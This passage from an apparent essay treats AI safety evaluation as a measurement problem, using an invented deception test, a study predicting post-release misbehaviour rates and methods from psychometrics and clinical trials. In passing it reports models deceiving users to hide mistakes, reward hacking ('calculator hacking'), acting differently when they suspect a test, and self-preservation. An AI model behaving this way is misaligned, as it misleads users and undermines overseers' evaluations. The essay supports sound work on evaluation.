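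Physicists' poor record is therefore a weak argument against stating uncertainties. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant changed by 6.5 standard uncertainties between CODATA's 2006 and 2010 editions, because of a mistake in a theoretical calculation. The stated uncertainty made it obvious that the old value had been wrong by more than expected, as it did with Cornu's speed of light. Bailey could count failures only among results with stated uncertainties. A similar study of AI evaluations would have to leave out every system card that gives a deception rate, such as 12.0%, without an uncertainty.

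## Where AI behaviour differs from a physical quantity

The uncertainty budget for the invented deception evaluation assumes that the model has a deception rate to measure. Physicists can usually assume that the quantity they are measuring exists. Laboratories that disagree about the value of the gravitational constant still agree on what *G* is, because a law connects it to masses, distances and forces. No such law connects deception to other quantities. Models also change quickly, may react to being tested, and belong to companies that profit from good results.

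### What counts as deception

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem. Social scientists have for decades measured concepts such as democracy and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that distinguishes between the broad concept, its explicit definition, the instruments used to measure it and the resulting measurements.

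They find that AI researchers often build a test without first defining precisely what it should measure. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts.

A vague definition would cause the same trouble in the invented evaluation. Suppose people read all 500 responses and apply three definitions of deception:

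| A response is deceptive if it contains | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that the model's written reasoning shows it knew to be false | 24 | 4.8% |
| Any statement that the order records in the prompt contradict | 53 | 10.6% |
| Such a statement, or a true but misleading one | 85 | 17.0% |

Only the broadest definition puts the model over the developer's 15% limit, and running more scenarios would not make the three rates agree. If the evaluators left "deception" undefined and treated every rate from 4.8% to 17.0% as equally plausible, this would add a standard uncertainty of 6.1/√3, or 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 points for all the other lines of the budget combined.

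This is definitional uncertainty, and JCGM notes that any change in the detail of the definition changes it. The evaluators could therefore reduce it by choosing the middle definition and reporting "the rate of statements that the order records contradict". If readers then disagreed about only 10 of the 500 responses, the possible rates would span 2 percentage points instead of 12.

The narrower measurand is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of whether customers can trust the model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and which claims the measurement supports. In biology, for instance, a test may show that treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. The treatment may have suppressed production of the protein, or the cells may have broken it down faster. Similarly, a low rate of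 contradicted statements does not show that a model is honest, because the model may mislead people with true statements.

A developer could also choose whichever definition its model passes. Wallach and colleagues think writing the definition down separately from the grading software makes that choice easier to challenge, because people who cannot read the software can still read the definition. In their example of text that demeans social groups, people with disabilities might point out that the definition overlooks descriptions of them as "inspirational". Customers of the invented shop might insist on counting answers that are true but misleading.

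### Checking construct validity

Even when an attribute is clearly defined, a test for it may measure something else. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kg. Its readings are perfectly consistent but don't depend on the person's weight. They adopt the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict criterion that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

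By this criterion, the invented evaluation could fail even if every label were right. A model may have a low deception rate because it is honest, or because it doesn't notice that it mishandled the order. Evaluators can look for such problems by running several tests on, say, 20 models. Deception rates should agree with the results of other deception tests (*convergent validity*) and be less closely related to the results of tests of other attributes, such as reading comprehension (*discriminant validity*). If the models that read best also deceive most, the evaluators should check whether the weaker readers understood the scenarios.

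Checking convergent validity is like weighing the same object on an ordinary balance and a Kibble balance. But it gives weaker evidence, because physicists know why the two balances should agree, whereas two deception tests may agree because their designers made the same mistake.

### Choosing a population of scenarios

The physicists at Fermilab did not need a representative sample of muons, because all muons have the same magnetic anomaly. A model's deception rate depends on the situations it meets, and no complete list of situations exists. If θₕ is the deception rate in scenarios of type *h*, and *w*ₕ is the share of scenarios of that type, the overall rate is

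θ = Σ *w*ₕθₕ.

Suppose that in half of the invented templates the model has made a mistake it could hide, and that it deceives in 20% of those scenarios and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 10.5%. If such mistakes occur in only 2% of real conversations, the rate in ordinary use would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. Most of that comes from conversations with no such mistake, where the test would have found only two or three deceptive responses, too few to estimate the rate there precisely.

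Wallach and colleagues recommend choosing the population according to the purpose of the test. An evaluator might test typical use to learn what an ordinary user will encounter, or hostile use to develop safeguards. An unreleased model has no users, and conversations with an older model are an imperfect substitute because what people write depends on what the older model said to them. Evaluators can simulate users instead, but then they have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

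### When the model reacts to the test

Physicists can use the resistances of a voltmeter and a battery to calculate how much the meter disturbs the battery. Evaluators have no comparable theory of how a test affects a model, and the effect differs widely between models.

The effect can also depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps between safety evaluations and real use in the models that most often described the test's objective incorrectly. A battery's voltage doesn't depend on any such interpretation, but psychologists face this problem with human volunteers, who may guess the purpose of an experiment and act accordingly.

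Evaluators can include a range for the effect in the uncertainty budget, as in the invented evaluation, but they must check the range before reusing it for the next model. The best check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, which OpenAI has begun to track.

### Predicting behaviour after release

The most direct evidence comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An LLM judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the new model's release, in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before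 looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

The researchers compared the simulation with a conventional test made of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and the conventional test 54% of the time, little better than chance. This comparison covers only prohibited content, such as sexual material, because the conventional test did not include other behaviours. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

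Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The simulation's predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates and correlated strongly with them (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. It did better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The rates of 11 behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation did better for 8 of those.

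The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in training rewards that had appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the tools available to the model. These surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If they had been simulated perfectly, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

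Replaying real conversations also largely solves the problem of test cues. In the replays, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in conventional evaluations.

In the study, the same judge scored the simulated and the real replies, so the predictions could look accurate even if the judge missed half of the deceptive replies in both. The simulation also cannot replace tests for rare dangers, because the researchers' threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 cases per 100,000 replies, and a rarer behaviour could still do serious harm.

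Outside evaluators cannot normally see a company's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public collections as a substitute. Williams and colleagues found that one such collection, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative predictions.

Little comparable evidence exists for other tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of 37 behaviours, leaves the comparison of scores with incident reports and user complaints to future work. Companies do monitor their products, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether, for example, it helps users verify its answers.

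### Models that last for months

Physicists have measured *G* for more than two centuries, and NIST's latest attempt took ten years. Most AI models would be obsolete long before such a project finished. But metrologists also measure short-lived things. A hospital laboratory can analyse a blood sample within hours because it has already tested its method on other samples. Evaluators can calibrate the judge and study the effect of prompt wording before a new model arrives, then check that the results still hold for that model.

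For many of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate in GPT-5.2 was a good predictor of the rate in GPT-5.4. It was a poor predictor for others, and evaluators could not have known in advance which behaviours those would be.

A released model's behaviour may also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour often changed more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it. OpenAI updated the system prompts during these periods, and people's reasons for using ChatGPT may also have changed. A rate measured in real use should therefore be reported with its date, much as the length of a steel rod is reported with its temperature.

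A stored copy of a model's weights stays the same, unlike a metal reference mass, which can wear or corrode. If someone keeps the copy and the software that runs it, another laboratory can repeat a test on an identical model years later.

### Who designs the tests

Publishing a test of AI models can change the behaviour it measures, because it gives developers a reason to train for the test, whereas publishing a new way to measure gravity does not change gravity. Truong and Koyejo describe a safety benchmark that regulators use to check compliance. Developers learn to score well on its items while other dangers remain, and the benchmark gradually stops measuring safety. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

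Developers also write many of the tests themselves. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), a law article, argues that companies and governments talk about these evaluations as if they were technical standards. Normally, experts at a recognised body agree on a standard, and evaluators then test products against it. In AI, the evaluations came first and have taken the place of standards. Abdu and Jacobs warn that this comparison gives evaluations "unearned authority and legitimacy" and hides political choices about whose safety matters. Because there are many competing benchmarks and little agreement on which to use, companies can choose the ones that suit them.

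In US Senate testimony, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of aircraft and cars, and called for funding for research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read his comparison and his call for funding as an argument for delaying regulation.

Abdu and Jacobs's concern also applies to the language of physics. A result of 13.5 ± 8.0% looks scientific, but no uncertainty budget can show that 15% is an acceptable limit. In the invented case, the developer chose that number. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They want agreement on meaningful standards before anyone designs the evaluations, with the public taking part in both.

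A full uncertainty budget can also weaken a developer's claims. The model seems to pass with a raw rate of 12.0%, but according to the budget there is about a one in three chance that it doesn't. A developer who wanted only to appear authoritative would do better to publish the raw rate alone. However, the budget protects readers only if someone independent can check it, since a developer could omit an inconvenient entry or choose a favourable range for the test cues.

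### Methods from other fields

Physicists are not the only people who have worked on measurement, and several other fields deal with objects more like AI models.

| Field | What it adds to the methods of physics | Mathematics it shares with physics |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometrics | Ways to check whether test items measure the same trait | Adding variances from separate sources |
| Safety engineering | Severity of failures, reliability targets and incident reports | Upper limits on the rates of rare events |
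| Clinical trials | Effects on people, and gradual release | Standard error of a difference between two groups |

Psychometricians infer *latent traits*, such as reading ability, from many answers. Their *item response theory* uses the same equation as the simple version of NIST's mixed model. The standard error of an AI model's estimated ability is 1/√(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's chance of answering each item correctly. On a 100-item test, the standard error is 0.20 on the theory's logarithmic scale if the model has a 50% chance on each item, and 0.46 if it has a 95% chance. The test therefore measures the stronger model less than half as precisely.

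Generalisability theory adds variances in the same way as an uncertainty budget, but it can express the result differently. Its *generalisability coefficient* is

*G* = σ²(model)/[σ²(model) + σ²(error)],

where σ(model) is the true spread between models, σ(error) is the error in comparing them, and *G* has nothing to do with gravity. If the error is 4.0 points and the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the coefficient is 0.90. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, it is 0.50. The coefficient shows how well a test can rank a particular group of models. For deciding whether one model is below 15%, the uncertainty in points is more useful.

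Psychometricians can also find faulty items without reading them all. If the best models tend to get an item wrong and the worst get it right, the answer key may be wrong. Truong and Koyejo report that on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty.

Whether AI models have traits like people's is less certain. A statistical analysis in *Pressure Reveals Character* found one general factor behind the scores for the 37 behaviours, and only self-preservation was negatively related to it. That factor may reflect a real trait, but similar training or a shared bias in grading could produce the same pattern. Wallach and colleagues caution against using tests designed for people on AI systems without adapting the tests first.

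Safety engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same 70% success rate can behave very differently. If one always fails the same 30% of tasks, its users can avoid those tasks. If the other has a 70% chance of success on every task, it will complete a given task five times in a row only 17% of the time. In a study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

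The mathematics of rare AI failures is the same as in the search for rare particle decays. If an agent has no failures in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without one. Unlike decays, AI failures also differ in how much harm they do. In aviation, where this is also true, aircraft must meet stricter reliability targets for failures with worse consequences. Aviation also has an anonymous system for reporting incidents, which the Princeton researchers recommend as a model for AI.

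Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by combining the failure rates of separate parts. This is harder with AI, because two monitors built on similar models may miss the same dangerous actions, just as two LLM judges may make the same mistakes.

Clinical trials are the closest match for measuring a model's effect on people. The *Singapore Consensus* describes *uplift studies*, which compare how well people perform a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. If 60 of 200 people succeed with the system and 40 of 200 succeed without it, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 4.3, using the same formula as for two separate sets of scenarios. Assigning people to the groups at random prevents more skilled people from choosing the AI system and making it look more helpful than it is.

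The *Singapore Consensus* suggests that field tests of AI could begin with small, controlled trials and expand gradually, as drug trials do. Medicine also has long experience of regulating tests whose sponsors profit from good results. But a drug stays the same during years of trials, while an AI developer may replace its model before a trial of that length is over. The results would then apply to a product that people no longer use.
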